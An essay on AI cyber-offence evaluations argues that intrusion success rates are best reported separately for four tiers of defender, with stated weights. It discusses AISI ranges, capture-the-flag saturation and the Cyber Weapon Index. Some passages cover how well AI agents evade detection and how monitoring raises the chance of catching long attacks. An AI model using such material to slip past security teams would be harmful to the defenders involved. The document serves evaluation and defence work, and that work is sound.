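# Reporting AI Intrusion Test Results by Defender Tier

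## How AI intrusion ability is tested and what the defender contributes

An intrusion test is a controlled trial in which an AI model tries to break into a computer network built or lent for the purpose. Government institutes, AI companies and security firms run these tests to learn how dangerous a model would be if an attacker used it. They often publish a single score, such as the number of successful break-ins out of ten attempts. That score depends on the network as well as the model. The same model would perform very differently against a corner shop with an old router and a bank with security analysts working overnight. Testers who report by defender tier show this difference by giving a separate success rate for each class of defender. Anyone who wants to estimate harm then has to state how many organisations belong to each class.

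### What the agent does

A language model only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a scaffold, which is a program that runs the model's text as commands on a computer, returns the output, and lets the model choose the next command. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes agents that work alone over many steps towards a set goal, such as finding a protected piece of data.

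Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes one such test. The agent had a machine running Kali Linux (an operating system that comes with attack tools) and a connection to a fictional company's network, but no login details. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the company's research division, and it got no hints about the route.

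From a position like that, an agent usually begins by scanning to see which machines respond and what software they run. It looks for a known flaw or an insecure setting, uses it to get onto one machine, searches that machine for passwords, and tries those passwords on the next. Many attempts fail, and the agent has to backtrack. It can do all this without a human at the keyboard. During one hacking contest in 2025, Anthropic left its model Claude solving challenges while the researcher in charge moved into his new apartment.

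A test result depends on the scaffold as well as the model, even when the headline names only the model. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 in several scaffolds and compared it with ten human professionals. GPT-5 outscored five of the ten in their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, two in OpenAI's Codex, and none in a third scaffold, CyAgent.

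### Puzzles, ranges and live networks

The simplest kind of test is the capture-the-flag puzzle. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the player connects to a vulnerable server and earns points by finding a secret string of text (the flag) on it. A computer can grade the puzzle by comparing two strings, which makes hundreds or thousands of runs practical. Public puzzles also provide a human baseline, because many people have already played them. However, players often post their solutions online, so a model may have been trained on them.

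Capture-the-flag puzzles vary widely in difficulty. Anthropic reported that Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges in PicoCTF, a contest aimed at high-school students, in March 2025, but none in the much harder PlaidCTF in April. Whether it is true that Claude can solve such puzzles therefore depends on the contest.

Even a hard puzzle does not closely resemble a company's network. Ghanem complained that most puzzles run only on Linux servers, that every machine in a puzzle can see every other, that false trails are rare, and that puzzles with good defensive monitoring are very hard to find. Because of these gaps, AISI put most of its effort into cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for intrusion tests or training. A range can mix operating systems, place firewalls between departments, and hide a document on one machine that reveals the layout of another part of the network. The tester can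 also check for a real effect, such as data copied out of the network or a disturbed industrial controller, whereas in a puzzle the tester can check only whether the string was found.

Ranges are expensive to build. Ghanem's theory is that good ones are scarce because the people with the skills to make them are busy defending real systems, which he thinks is probably as it should be. Ranges also simplify in two ways that affect how their results read:

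- The builder of a range may have planted a route to the goal, in which case the tester knows before the start that the network can fall. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) draws this contrast between an early, weakly defended range and a later one with stronger controls and no planted route.
- The agent may start inside. Ghanem's ranges assumed that the attacker had already gained a first foothold, so the phishing email or stolen password that usually comes first dropped out of the test. The difference between breaking in and starting inside is easy to miss in coverage of the results, as Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, pointed out.

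The most realistic test is to run the agent on a network that people actually use. Lin and colleagues did this on the computer science networks of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks. On paper, the university was fairly well defended, with monthly vulnerability scans, strict patching rules, and intrusion detection on the systems it rated as higher risk. Because real users depended on the machines, the rules forbade destructive actions, a researcher watched every agent and could stop it, and a member of the university's IT department followed the logs in case something broke. The better of the two ARTEMIS configurations submitted 11 findings, of which 9 were valid, and placed second among ten humans and several agents.

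That figure is based on points contestants earned for each weakness, according to its technical difficulty and seriousness. The scoring didn't cover whether an attacker would have taken over the university. The IT staff knew about the exercise and were watching for accidents, which is a different job from throwing an intruder out. The study is good evidence about skill in a messy real environment, but it doesn't give the probability that an attack on such a university would succeed.

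### How testers count success

The simplest measure is the share of runs in which the agent reaches the goal. Testers repeat the run because a model's behavior varies between attempts. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts.

When no run succeeds, the success rate is zero both for a model that nearly finished the attack and for one that made little progress, so testers also count the steps an agent completes. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* divides an attack on a simulated corporate network into 32 steps. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), OpenAI's GPT-4o of August 2024 averaged 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 of February 2026 averaged 9.8. The best single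 run, across all budgets, reached step 22. Because some steps take longer than others, those 22 steps are more than two thirds of the list but correspond to roughly 6 of the 14 hours that a human expert would need for the whole attack. Step counts also don't reliably measure harm, since an attacker who stalls at step 22 may have stolen something valuable or nothing.

Testers and attackers can get more effort from an agent by letting it use more tokens. On the same ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the person running the agent needed no extra expertise. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the token budget. Using more tokens also takes more time and money. In the test that Help Net Security covered, the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. For the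 live university network, Lin and colleagues put the cost of one ARTEMIS variant at $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional tester.

Another measure, the time horizon, expresses ability as a length of task. Testers estimate how long a human expert would need for each of many small tasks, then calculate the task length at which the model succeeds at a chosen rate. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, given 2.5 million tokens per task. The token limit is deliberately low because, without it, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

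None of these measures accounts for the defender. A run counts as complete whether the agent avoided detection or set off fifty alarms, and in the ranges AISI was using in April 2026, there was no penalty for setting off an alarm.

### Hardening, detection and response

A defender can counter intrusions through hardening, detection and response. Hardening means leaving fewer weaknesses to find and limiting what an attacker gains from each one. Detection means noticing that an attack is under way. Response means stopping it, for instance by cutting an infected machine off from the network or cancelling a stolen password.

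The advice that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave in December 2026 covers hardening, detection and response, going by the list in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The hardening measures are taking services off the internet that don't need to be there, fixing vulnerabilities within hours and protecting administrators' accounts. The detection measure is continuous monitoring for signs of compromise. The response measure is being able to isolate and restore compromised systems while critical services keep running. Anthropic divided the work similarly when it entered Claude in contests where teams defend a network against live human attackers, and assigned hardening and incident response to separate specialised agents.

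Hardening takes place before an attack begins and protects a system even when nobody is monitoring it. But if one vulnerability remains and nobody is watching, an agent with a large enough budget can keep searching for it for days.

Good monitoring makes a long attack harder to complete undetected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each command an agent runs has a 1 in 50 chance of raising an alarm, independently of the others. The chance of raising no alarm in 100 commands is 0.98^100, or about 13%, and an intrusion that takes thousands of commands would almost certainly raise at least one. Real alarms aren't independent, and a careful attacker picks commands that are less likely to raise them, so the calculation shows only the direction of the effect.

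Detection does little without a response. If nobody reads a weekend alarm until Monday, the attacker can keep working until then. How quickly defenders need to respond depends on the agent's speed. If a run takes 15 hours, a team that isolates machines within an hour of an alarm has a real chance to interfere, while a contractor who checks once a week has almost none.

Some evidence suggests that breaking in and staying unnoticed are separate skills. The security firm Irregular tests them with different sets of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success of 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. The earlier model's attack score was already near the maximum, so the comparison can't show how much the newer model improved at attacks. The evasion score had plenty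 of room to rise but barely changed. The 52% is a score on Irregular's tasks and shouldn't be read as the chance of evading a real security team.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that assessments now likely need to include a real team of defenders. They add that such tests are much more complex and expensive to construct, and that the result depends on how good the defenders are.

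### Four tiers of defender

A defender tier is a group of organisations with defences similar enough that one success rate can describe an attack on any of them. Official maturity schemes vary in where they set the boundaries, but four working tiers capture the main differences.

- **Unmanaged:** the organisation installs updates irregularly and nobody monitors anything, like a village sports club whose membership list lives on the treasurer's old laptop.
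- **Baseline:** it keeps software patched, requires a second factor such as a phone code at login, and runs endpoint protection (software on each computer that blocks suspicious programs), like a dental practice with a competent IT contractor.
- **Hardened:** it has also divided its network into segments and locked down its administrators' accounts, but relies on automated protection alone, like a medium-sized manufacturer that keeps its factory machines apart from its office computers and has no security staff on duty.
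- **Actively defended:** it has everything the hardened organisation has, plus people or systems that watch the network and respond, like a large bank with a security team working around the clock.

The examples are only illustrations, since some banks are badly run and some sports clubs have a skilled network engineer among their members. The step from the unmanaged tier to the hardened tier mostly makes systems harder to break into, though endpoint software also blocks some attacks automatically. Detection and response become a full part of the defense only in the last tier.

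### Conditional and overall rates

The tier success rate is the probability that a given model, with a given budget and starting position, reaches its objective against a defender of a given tier. This rate is conditional on the defender's tier, whereas an overall rate averages over a whole population of defenders.

Medicine uses the same pair of ideas. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 0.2% of people under 65 die in a year and 4% of people over 65 do. In a town where 10% of residents are over 65, the overall death rate is 0.58%. In a retirement town where 30% are, it is 1.34%. The retirement town looks more than twice as deadly, although people of the same age face the same risk in both towns. Even if excellent doctors made its death rates a quarter lower in both age groups, its overall rate would still be about 1%, well above the first town's.

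For intrusions, the tiers take the place of the age groups. The overall rate is the sum, over the four tiers, of each tier's share of the population multiplied by its tier success rate:

overall rate = (share₁ × rate₁) + (share₂ × rate₂) + (share₃ × rate₃) + (share₄ × rate₄)

The shares make up the defender mix, which is the assumed distribution of organisations across the tiers. An intrusion test can help estimate the rates, but the shares have to come from another source, such as a survey of how organisations run their computers.

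## Why one intrusion score cannot say how much harm to expect

Publishing a single intrusion score means assuming a mix of defenders, usually without stating it. The mix matters because a model's success depends on the defender. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near the maximum on Irregular's simulated network attacks, but according to Help Net Security it failed every attempt at Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range. Those two tests came from different organisations and differed in more than their defences. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *PACEbench*. They gave seven models known flaws to exploit, some on unprotected servers and some behind a web application firewall, which blocks suspicious requests to a website. The models broke into some of the unprotected servers, but none got past a firewall in five attempts at each challenge.

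Real defenders differ at least as much as these test servers. In ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, Florian Pouchet of the consultancy Wavestone says the most exposed businesses are often in less regulated sectors, where security tends to be less mature.

A single score therefore has to combine results from different defenders, and averaging them gives each tier a weight. If eight of a tester's ten tests are on undefended machines, those machines get 80% of the weight. If all the tests are on one network, that network's tier gets 100%. Counting all four tiers equally isn't neutral either, because it treats village sports clubs and large banks as equally common or equally important. The choice of weights affects the score unless the model does equally well against every tier.

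Liu and colleagues state their weights: 0.2 for single flaws, 0.3 for networks that mix vulnerable and safe machines, 0.3 for attacks that pass through several machines, and 0.2 for servers behind firewalls. If each category's score is the share of its challenges solved, a model that solved every challenge except those behind firewalls would score 0.8. An earlier version of the score, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), used weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the last for how well a model could secure a system. Those earlier weights aimed to give a balanced picture of a model's competence, which is reasonable but doesn't require considering how common each kind of target is.

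Most testers don't state how much weight each defender tier gets in a score, so the weights depend on which tests were convenient to build. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, and most of them measure how well a model writes code to exploit a flaw. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) relies on a suite of capture-the-flag puzzles and concedes that such puzzles are "at best a proxy" for real operations against active defenders. In July 2026 AISI's ranges still had no active defenders, so the actively defended tier had a weight of zero. Testers had a good reason to begin with easy targets. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. They would all have scored zero against a working security team.

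### The Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen (2026), a US consulting firm, ranks models with a single number, the Cyber Weapon Index (CWI). Its formula is:

CWI = (VRS + KCAS) / 2

The Vulnerability Research Score (VRS) measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled software without seeing the source code. The Kill Chain Attainment Score (KCAS) measures how far a model gets through an intrusion, from the first network scan to full administrative control. Each model tries the intrusion both with and without login details. The October 28, 2026 update covered 30 models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked first and took full control of the test network in every attempt.

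Half of this score involves no defender, because the model only searches a program for flaws. The other half comes from a single test network. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which introduced the index, describes that network as "live, defended" and lists intrusion-detection sensors among the records used for scoring. It doesn't say whether anyone acted on an alarm, so a reader can't tell whether the network belongs in the hardened tier or the actively defended one.

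Averaging the two halves also hides differences that matter to defenders. In the first ranking, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both scored 38, although Muse Spark would be a much greater threat to the network's owner. It scored 20 for finding flaws and 56 for intrusion, and it took over the network. Kimi K3 scored 38 on both and moved between machines but never took control.

In Booz Allen's own tests, deception and other techniques designed to mislead AI attackers cut the attackers' success by more than 95%. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* points out that nobody has verified this figure independently and that the firm sells such a product. But even a much smaller effect would mean that the same model poses very different risks to a company that uses these defenses and one that doesn't, and the index gives the model only one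 score.

The index is useful for comparing models under identical conditions and tracking their progress. Those conditions exclude scaffolds, which make a large difference. Claude Sonnet 5 placed 15th of 18 in the first ranking but rivalled the leader when it had a scaffold. The index also doesn't contain the results needed to know how a dental practice or a bank would fare.

### Two invented models with the same average

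The following example shows how much can depend on the missing weights. Every figure in it is invented.

| Defender tier | Model A's success rate | Model B's success rate | Share of organisations | Share of potential loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanaged | 0.90 | 0.70 | 60% | 10% |
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 | 30% | 20% |
| Hardened | 0.10 | 0.25 | 9% | 40% |
| Actively defended | 0.00 | 0.05 | 1% | 30% |

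The unweighted average of the four rates is 0.375 for both models, so a tester who published only that average would rate them equally dangerous.

Weighting the tiers by number of organisations puts model A ahead:

A: (0.60 × 0.90) + (0.30 × 0.50) + (0.09 × 0.10) + (0.01 × 0.00) = 0.699

B: (0.60 × 0.70) + (0.30 × 0.50) + (0.09 × 0.25) + (0.01 × 0.05) = 0.593

If each model attacked 10,000 organisations once, A would break into 6,990 and B into 5,930. A's lead comes from the 6,000 unmanaged organisations, where A would succeed 5,400 times and B 4,200 times.

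Weighting each tier by its share of potential loss reverses the order. A tier's potential loss is the total its organisations would lose if an intruder succeeded against all of them.

A: (0.10 × 0.90) + (0.20 × 0.50) + (0.40 × 0.10) + (0.30 × 0.00) = 0.230

B: (0.10 × 0.70) + (0.20 × 0.50) + (0.40 × 0.25) + (0.30 × 0.05) = 0.285

If the potential loss were £1 billion, A's expected damage would be £230 million and B's would be £285 million. B's total is higher mainly because of the hardened tier, where its expected damage is £100 million and A's is £40 million. A charity that helps small organisations should worry more about A, and a regulator of banks and power companies should worry more about B.

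The order can reverse because each model is better against a different kind of defender. If B did at least as well as A in every tier, no choice of weights could put A ahead, but the weights would still affect the estimate of harm. The same test results give Model A an overall rate of 0.699 with one set of weights and 0.230 with the other. Real weights of the second kind would require data on potential losses as well as a count of organisations.

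### When every model passes

A score from undefended tests also becomes less informative as models improve. In research for RAND, a US research organisation, Sperisen and colleagues gave people eight hours and a chatbot from August 2025 to solve capture-the-flag puzzles. Almost nobody solved the harder ones, even among participants with technical backgrounds. The researchers then gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running models available in April 2026. It solved each puzzle in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. In their June 2026 report, the researchers conclude that such puzzles may be approaching saturation, the point at which the strongest models all get full marks and the test can no longer rank them.

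Suppose the invented models A and B both improve until they always break into unmanaged networks, and nothing else changes. A score based only on unmanaged networks would be 1.00 for each, although B would still be two and a half times as likely as A to break into a hardened network. If B then became much better at attacking banks, its score would stay at 1.00.

Harder tests can still separate models that easy tests can't. On Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular also published the results by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. These groups aren't defender tiers, and the model did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, which suggests that Irregular's predictions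 of difficulty were imperfect. But without the breakdown, readers couldn't tell that the model solved no Elite challenges.

Even a hard test may soon stop distinguishing between models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra also solved it in every run it finished, so the two models now differ only in how long they take and how much they cost to run. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, both more than two and a half times the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra. To separate them by success rate, testers would need a network with stronger defences, such as a team that responds to alarms.

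### Three objections to reporting by tier

One objection is that a company needs a single number to decide whether to release a model. Four success rates don't determine that decision by themselves.

Economists have had a similar argument about combining a country's health, income and education into one score. Ravallion (2012), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, warned that country rankings can be sensitive to the weights, and doubted how much such indices add to a "dashboard" that shows each component separately. Decancq and Lugo, in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, accept that someone has to choose weights, but argue that the choice involves value judgements and should be open to public scrutiny. Intrusion testers can address both concerns by publishing the four rates, an overall rate, and its weights. Readers who disagree with the weights can then recalculate the overall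 rate, which they can't do from a score of 0.375 alone.

Some decisions depend on the success rate against strong defenders, not on an average. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* explains that OpenAI's definition of "High" cyber capability includes developing working attacks on previously unknown flaws in "well-defended systems". A success rate of 0.90 against unmanaged networks is almost no evidence that a model has reached that threshold.

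Publishers could still choose the weights after seeing the results. With the invented table above, that would let them make either model look worse. They can avoid suspicion by announcing their weights before the test.

Another objection is that tests with active defenders are expensive and their results depend on the defenders' skill, as Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge. Zero Energy took months to build even without a security team.

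AI defenders might reduce the cost, and a tester could use the same ones against every model. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests between attacking and defending agents. The defenders patched successfully 54.3% of the time, while the attackers gained initial access 28.3% of the time. The defenders' advantage disappeared once the researchers judged them under operational constraints, so even an automated test's result depends on what counts as a successful defence. A test against AI defenders also can't show how a bank's human analysts would have done. The reason to test by tier is that the defenders' skill affects the result. Testers can account for this by describing the defending team, including its size, working hours and tools.

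If the test is still too expensive, the tester can write "untested" in the table. Suppose nobody had tested the invented model A against active defenders, so its rate there could be anything from 0 to 1. Its overall rate would lie between 0.699 and 0.709 if weighted by number of organisations, and between 0.23 and 0.53 if weighted by potential loss. The test would therefore add little to an estimate of the number of victims, but someone estimating losses would have a strong reason to pay for it.

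Finally, a published table could do harm by making strong defenders complacent or by helping attackers find weak ones. The security manager of a hardened company might see model A's 0.10 and relax. That would be a mistake even if the figure were exact, because 0.10 is the chance that a single attack succeeds. Over ten independent attacks, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

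A low rate may also reflect a weak test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside researchers have reportedly used scaffolding to reveal greater abilities in some models than developers had measured before release. Testers should publish the date, scaffold and token budget with each rate, and state which defences were missing. Peter Haigh of the NCSC set a good example when he discussed the Zero Energy result. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he said it didn't prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and wasn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, which should discourage complacency.

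The risk of helping attackers seems small, because they already know that unpatched systems are easier to break into and the table names no organisations. Tom Lovell of the IT firm Infinity Group says in ITPro's article that AI has made it quicker and cheaper for attackers to search for exposed systems. An attacker would gain more from learning how a model got past a particular defence. Irregular left out such details when it described the flaws that GPT-6 Astra found in widely used software, and testers can do the same when they publish success rates by tier.

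## Sorting defenders into tiers

Testers measure the success rate for each tier and surveyors estimate the share of defenders in each tier, so both groups must define terms like "hardened" the same way. If testers use "hardened" for a network with locked-down administrator accounts and surveyors use it for any company with a written security policy, the overall rate is meaningless.

### Conditions for a usable scheme

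A tier scheme that works for both groups has to meet five conditions.

1. The tiers don't overlap. Otherwise surveyors could count the same organisation twice, or put it wherever they prefer.
2. They cover everyone, including the sports club whose treasurer has never heard of a security standard.
3. A tester can build each tier in a range. "Installs critical updates within 14 days" can be built, but "senior managers take security seriously" can't.
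4. A surveyor or auditor can recognise each tier in a real organisation, by asking questions that the person answering can get right.
5. Success rates vary less within a tier than between tiers.

The last condition is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the invented model A, which breaks into baseline organisations half the time, succeeds 40% of the time against four fifths of them and 90% of the time against the rest, which have a forgotten old remote-access device. The average is (0.8 × 40%) + (0.2 × 90%) = 50%. But a tester who builds one typical baseline network will build the first kind and report 40%. In a country where the two kinds are equally common, the true rate is 65%. The tier's success rate would then depend on a hidden mix of organisations, which is the problem tiers were meant to solve.

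Statisticians can check this condition by splitting the variance of the success rates into two parts:

between tiers = the sum, over the tiers, of share × (tier success rate − overall rate)²

within tiers = the sum, over the tiers, of share × (variance of success rates inside the tier)

With the invented shares of organisations used earlier (60%, 30%, 9% and 1%), the variance between tiers is 0.073 for model A. If only the baseline tier is mixed, the variance within tiers is 0.30 × 0.04 = 0.012. The scheme passes because the tiers account for about 86% of the variation. The baseline rate could still mislead someone who applied it to another country. Real figures would require building several different networks for each tier.

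### Five existing schemes

Several organisations already grade security. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, sorts 153 safeguards into three Implementation Groups. NIST, the US standards institute, has four tiers in its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, from Partial to Adaptive. Cyber Essentials is a British certificate for five basic technical controls. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) has three levels for US defence contractors. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out five security levels for AI developers.

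| Scheme | No overlap | Covers everyone | Can be built in a range | Recognisable in a survey or audit | Similar success rates within a tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIS groups | Yes, by highest group completed | Nothing below the first group | Mostly | By self-assessment | Doubtful in the second group |
| NIST tiers | Boundaries need judgement | Yes | No | By self-assessment | No |
| Cyber Essentials | Yes, certified or not | Yes, but the uncertified are a mixture | Yes | Yes | No |
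| CMMC | Yes, by highest level achieved | Defence contractors only | Mostly | Yes | Doubtful in Level 2 |
| RAND levels | Yes | AI developers only | Only from the lists of measures | With difficulty | True by definition |

The CIS Implementation Groups come with a detailed list of controls, which a tester needs. But a group is a target that a company picks based on its risks and resources, so one that tells a surveyor it's in Group 2 may have finished the safeguards or only just started. Group 2 also introduces network segmentation and centralised security alerts together, so it covers parts of both the hardened and actively defended tiers.

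NIST's tiers describe how rigorously an organisation governs and manages its cyber risk. A bank and a hospital could both reach the third tier, Repeatable, with formal policies that they review regularly, and still run completely different networks. A tester therefore couldn't work out what network to build from the tier alone.

Cyber Essentials sets concrete requirements for firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access and malware protection, and holders must fix serious vulnerabilities within 14 days. Cyber Essentials Plus adds a hands-on technical check of the same controls. This gives better evidence about an organisation's defences but doesn't put it in a higher tier. The certificate only sets a minimum, so a dental practice and a bank with analysts working overnight can both hold one. The lack of a certificate is even weaker evidence of an organisation's tier, since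 plenty of well-defended organisations have never applied.

CMMC has 15 requirements at Level 1 and 110 at Level 2, and Level 3 adds 24 more, including a security operations centre that runs around the clock. That makes Level 3 a good match for the actively defended tier. CMMC has no level for a network that is hardened but unmonitored, because Level 2 already requires contractors to monitor their systems and handle incidents.

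None of these schemes will do as it stands, but a surveyor could borrow from their control lists and sort organisations into the four working tiers with three questions:

1. Do all your machines get critical updates within 14 days and run endpoint protection, and does logging in remotely require a second factor?
2. Is your network divided into segments, and do administrators have separate, protected accounts?
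3. Does someone respond to security alarms at any hour?

An organisation's first "no" determines its tier. A first "no" to question 1 makes it unmanaged, to question 2 baseline, and to question 3 hardened. An organisation that answers yes to every question is actively defended. Each organisation falls into exactly one tier, and a tester can build a network to match each set of answers. Some respondents will overstate their defences, so an auditor should check a sample. The tier weights account for how many organisations are in each tier.

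### Tiers defined by the attackers they withstand

Each of RAND's levels, by contrast, refers to an attacker. A Level 1 system can probably stop amateurs, a Level 3 system can probably stop criminal gangs, and a Level 5 system can probably stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. This suits RAND's purpose of helping AI companies decide how much protection their models need. A company worried about criminal gangs can look up Level 3 and the measures that go with it.

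Defining a tier by the attackers it can withstand is circular in an intrusion test. Suppose a tier contains every network that can withstand a competent criminal gang. To decide whether a network belongs there, the tester has to know how an attack on it would go. If a model is about as capable as a gang, its success rate in that tier will then be close to zero by definition. Any model's success rate would be high up to the model's own level and low beyond it. A reader would learn where the tester had ranked the model, but not how patching or monitoring affects its success rate.

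The tiers would also shift whenever attackers improved. If criminal gangs started using better AI, some networks that could once withstand them would drop a tier, even though their owners had changed nothing. The success rate in the original tier would stay low because those networks would no longer be in it. All the added danger would appear as a change in the defender mix, which a survey about firewalls and updates would not detect.

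Someone running a survey can make the same mistake on a smaller scale by classifying organisations as weak because they had a breach last year. FAIR's resistance strength raises a related problem because analysts rate a defender on a scale of attackers' ability.

It is better to define a tier by its controls and treat the claim about which attackers it stops as a prediction. RAND's report lists recommended measures for each level, so a tester could build a network with the Level 3 measures, let several models attack it, and see whether it keeps them out.

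### A hospital with old scanners

A hospital might have an excellent security team on duty day and night, but also medical scanners that run a version of Windows that no longer gets updates and would cost millions to replace. The hospital would answer no to question 1, which would put it in the unmanaged tier with the village sports club. That seems wrong, but it doesn't belong in the actively defended tier with the bank either.

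How much the team makes up for the scanners depends on how the attacker works. In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's Fouad Matin says that brute-force attacks, which depend on a model working for a long time, "would be caught pretty easily" in any defended environment. This is an opinion rather than a test result, and it is about long attacks. An attacker may quickly compromise a machine with a well-known flaw.

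This example uses the invented models A and B, with invented figures throughout, to show how this affects a single scale. Suppose A is noisy, and a security team stops 98% of its attacks that would otherwise succeed. B is quieter. The team stops 80% of its attacks on a hardened network, where B needs many steps, but only half on the hospital's old machines, where it needs fewer. The table shows the resulting success rates, with A's first in each cell.

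| Hardening | Nobody responds to alarms | A team responds to alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular updates | 0.90 / 0.70 | 0.02 / 0.35 |
| Baseline | 0.50 / 0.50 | untested |
| Hardened | 0.10 / 0.25 | 0.00 / 0.05 |

The four working tiers are the three cells in the left-hand column plus the bottom right one. The hospital is at the top right, and the hardened manufacturer is at the bottom left. A breaks into the manufacturer more often than the hospital (0.10 against 0.02), but B breaks into the hospital more often (0.35 against 0.25). The hospital therefore belongs above the manufacturer on a difficulty scale made for A, and below it on one made for B.

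A single ordered scale works as long as the same defenders are harder for every model. Testers need a grid instead if an organisation can be strong in hardening but weak in detection and response, or the reverse, and models differ in how well they avoid detection. AISI already treats hardening and active defence as separate obstacles. In a passage about Zero Energy that Mathur quotes, it says a real attacker would also have to "avoid or outpace" any security team that was watching and responding.

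The grid costs two more test networks, and it isn't always worth the money. If very few organisations fall in the extra cells, and they account for little of the potential loss, the four tiers are good enough. But the extra cells may not be empty. Factories have old machines too, and a small firm can hire an outside company to watch its network, which puts it in the untested cell in the middle. I'd expect hospitals to be the better place to start

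, since an intrusion there can endanger patients.

### A careful firm with a careless supplier

A hardened manufacturer lets a small maintenance company log in to its network to service the machines. The maintenance company is only a baseline organisation. An attacker can break into it, steal the login, and enter the manufacturer's network without getting through its outer defences.

It's better to leave the manufacturer in its tier than to move it down to its supplier's, because the stolen login opens one part of the network and the attacker still faces the segmentation and the protected administrator accounts. The tester can instead change the starting position, which is already part of the definition of a tier success rate, and report one rate for an attack from outside and another for an attack from a supplier's account.

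Suppose, again with invented figures, that model B succeeds against the manufacturer 25% of the time from outside and 60% of the time from the supplier's account. B gets into baseline organisations like the supplier half the time, so the route through the supplier works with probability 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the direct route. If the attacker tries both and the two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.75 × 0.70), or about 48%, so the route through the supplier nearly doubles the manufacturer's risk.

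Testers are starting to distinguish between attacking from inside a network and attacking from outside it. A setup error in Zero Energy gave both of OpenAI's models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. According to Mathur, AISI will test the next version from both positions.

Some suppliers have much more access than a maintenance company. If an IT contractor holds the administrator passwords for a dental practice, an attacker who takes over the contractor's systems can take over the practice's too. For an attack by that route, the contractor's tier matters more than the practice's own.

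### Levels of defence in AI developers' thresholds

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out what they'll do when a model becomes dangerous, and some already specify a level of defence for the target. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collected the cyber thresholds of six member companies in February. Those of Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI referred to how well the target was protected, while those of Amazon, Anthropic and Google DeepMind described the model's abilities or the harm that might follow, without specifying a level of protection.

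OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds. A model can reach the lower one, High, by automating "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". It can reach Critical by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack "against hardened targets", given only a general goal. The thresholds don't list the controls that separate a hardened target from a reasonably hardened one. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the High threshold "sounds pretty vague".

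A model can also meet each threshold another way. It reaches High if it automates the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which needn't involve a hardened target. It reaches Critical if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.

In OpenAI's account of its first Critical rating, "hardened" describes software rather than a whole organisation. *Path to Astra* (2026) paraphrases the threshold as "many well-protected systems" and describes expert-led tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, then turned them into working attacks. This is strong evidence of skill, but it doesn't provide a success rate for any of the four tiers, because organisations in different tiers can use the same software. The sports club's treasurer may use the same browser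 as the bank, even though the club is unmanaged.

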